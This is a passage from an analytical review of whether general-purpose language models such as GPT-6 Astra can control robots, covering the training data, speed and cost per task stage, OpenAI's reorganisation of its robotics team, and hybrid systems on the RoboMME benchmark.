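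OpenAI did have people making such recordings. TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) reported in January, citing unnamed sources, that about 100 people were collecting data at the company's robotics lab, where workers were training an arm to do household tasks. This makes Vedder's account plausible but does not show that the recordings went into Astra.

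If Astra learned from no robot recordings or egocentric video, its ability to steer a gripper would have come from text, pictures, code and computer use. The shortage of robot data would then be a much weaker objection to scale than Goldberg thinks, and Gwern could count the ability as another that nobody had designed into a model. It would still not be due to scale alone, since OpenAI says that it also made advances in pretraining and reinforcement learning.

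If Vedder is right, OpenAI chose to include recordings of hands and robots and chose what the model should predict from them, which are both decisions about supervision structure. Astra would then be more like π0.5, which also combines general knowledge with robot data. Astra's success would support using scale together with carefully chosen data. It would still show that one general-purpose model can learn robotics alongside everything else, which counts against the need for a special architecture.

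The test results give indirect and mixed evidence on whether Astra was trained on robot data. The jump on RoboDojo from GPT-5.5's 0.9% to Astra's 22.5% would be expected if OpenAI had added such data. However, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which appeared within weeks of Astra, also did much better on Robocurve's tests than earlier models from the same companies. Either several developers added robot data at about the same time, or better general reasoning about images and space was enough to produce the gains. Astra's weak precision is consistent with having little training data involving physical contact, but models trained on thousands of hours of robot data also fail at precise tasks.

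OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the training mix. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the robot recordings and one without, and run both on RoboDojo.

### OpenAI folds its robotics team into general research

In November 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded its stand-alone robotics team. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the robotics researchers joined the main research team and the hardware staff joined the product development division. The company says it remains committed to robots, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to show a humanoid in 2027.

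OpenAI had closed an earlier robotics team in 2020, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later cited the shortage of robot data as one reason. This time, a spokesperson gave Shao a different explanation. At the start of 2026, the company's researchers had expected to make progress by building on video generators such as Sora, which have to capture something about how the physical world works. World action models such as DreamZero follow the same reasoning. The researchers changed their minds when general-purpose models, including Astra, proved able to control robots directly.

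Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the move as a sign that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". The bet is notable because OpenAI has seen its own unpublished results, but it is weak evidence that the bet is right, because the company was also cutting side projects, including Sora, as it prepared for a possible stock market listing. It reportedly lost $10.9 billion in its latest quarter.

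O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, is sceptical, because scores in simulation often do not carry over to real deployments. He also reports an argument by the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake that companies working on factory floors collect data about those sites that general datasets can't reproduce. This is a good argument about factories, but nobody has site-specific data for an unfamiliar kitchen, so a general-purpose model may have more of an advantage there.

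### Seconds of thought and dollars per step

Objects around a robot can keep moving while a model reasons, whereas the games in ARC-AGI-3 wait for its next move. Astra pauses for seconds between movements, which Williams judges far too slow for most robot tasks. According to 机器之心, when somebody tried to use Astra to control a walking four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, the robot ran for only five seconds. Slow reasoning can also cause overheating. In Robocurve's tests, Gemini 4 Argon sometimes reasoned for so long with an arm stretched out that the arm overheated.

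Leet and colleagues divided each model's total time and cost, including failed attempts, by the number of stages it completed, such as one object placed in the safe:

| Model and setting | Time per completed stage | Cost per completed stage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort, fastest service | 1.1 minutes | $4.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 1.7 minutes | $1.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 1.9 minutes | $1.67 |
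| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 4.2 minutes | $0.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 4.8 minutes | $2.36 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort, priority service | 8.5 minutes | $0.97 |

At these average rates, putting three objects in a safe and closing the lid would take the fastest configuration more than four minutes and cost about $18.

Supporters of general-purpose models can reply that speed and cost are improving even faster than scores. Between July and September, the best speed rose 4.4-fold and the lowest cost fell 6.2-fold, but different models set the two records. Astra's fastest service cost nearly twice as much per stage as GPT-5.6 Sol had. Comparing Sol with Astra at its ordinary speed gives a fairer measure of progress, and there Astra was about 2.5 times as fast and 29% cheaper.

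Researchers disagree about where this will lead. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model might eventually be very good at both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thinks Astra will not take over all of robotics, because it is too slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. It is also much too large to run on board, so a robot would probably need a small local model for when its internet connection fails.

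### Pairing Astra with a robot model

A robot can avoid some of this delay if the language model only decides what to do and a faster model carries it out. The idea predates Astra. In Google's 2022 system SayCan, Williams writes, a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, and separate software carried them out.

In *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?*, Chen, Fang and Liu (2026) built a current three-part system in which a general-purpose language model controls a robot. They tested it on RoboMME, a simulated benchmark of 16 tasks that depend on memory. In one task, containers cover some cubes and then swap places, and the robot has to uncover the right cube.

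Astra first uses the recorded images to choose one step, such as picking up the container at a particular point in the picture. π0.5 then carries it out in bursts of 16 small movements, looking at the scene again before each burst. After every burst, a four-billion-parameter monitor compares recent images with one from the start of the step to judge whether π0.5 has finished. If not, π0.5 continues with the same instruction; otherwise, Astra gets the updated record and chooses the next step.

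The system called Astra an average of 3.6 times per attempt. Consulting it before every burst would have taken about 25 calls. Attempts lasted 81 seconds on average, though the team left at least 20 seconds between calls, which may account for much of that time.

The table compares this system with others on the same benchmark. In one of them, from *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra itself moves the gripper.

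| What chooses the steps | What moves the robot | Success on RoboMME |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | π0.5 | 11.6% |
| π0.5, seeing only the current scene | π0.5 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with the monitor | π0.5 | 79.1% |
| the simulator's own correct answers | π0.5 | 84.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 92.1% |

Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Astra, adding the monitor and supplying a better history together produced a large gain. Chen and colleagues did not undo these changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. They also chose which images to send and which instructions to allow for each task. This would make the system harder to use in an unfamiliar kitchen.

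The two bottom rows are more surprising. Even when the instructions were always correct, π0.5 failed about 16% of the time, and Astra did better by moving the gripper itself. *LogLook* (2026) reports a 93.5% success rate for direct control on this benchmark, and finds that when a learned model carries out the steps, attempts are lost because of that model's own failures. The hybrid put a peg in a hole in nine of 50 attempts (18%), while Astra alone succeeded in 92%. Astra's success at this task is hard to reconcile with its complete failure to insert tubes on RoboDojo. The two benchmarks may require different levels of precision, and they also use different software to move the arm.

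Hybrids could still be useful. RoboMME mainly tests memory, where Astra is strong, but several robot models moved better than Astra on RoboDojo's precise and long tasks. A hybrid could gain more on those tasks if its robot model is good at the movements they require.

The RoboMME tests also couldn't show the main reason for building a hybrid. The simulator paused while Astra generated its answers, so Astra's slowness couldn't cause a failure. When Chen and colleagues let the simulator keep running in early trials, π0.5 used up all 1,300 permitted steps in most attempts before Astra's answer arrived. To learn which design suits a real kitchen, researchers would have to test both in real time, with things in the room moving.
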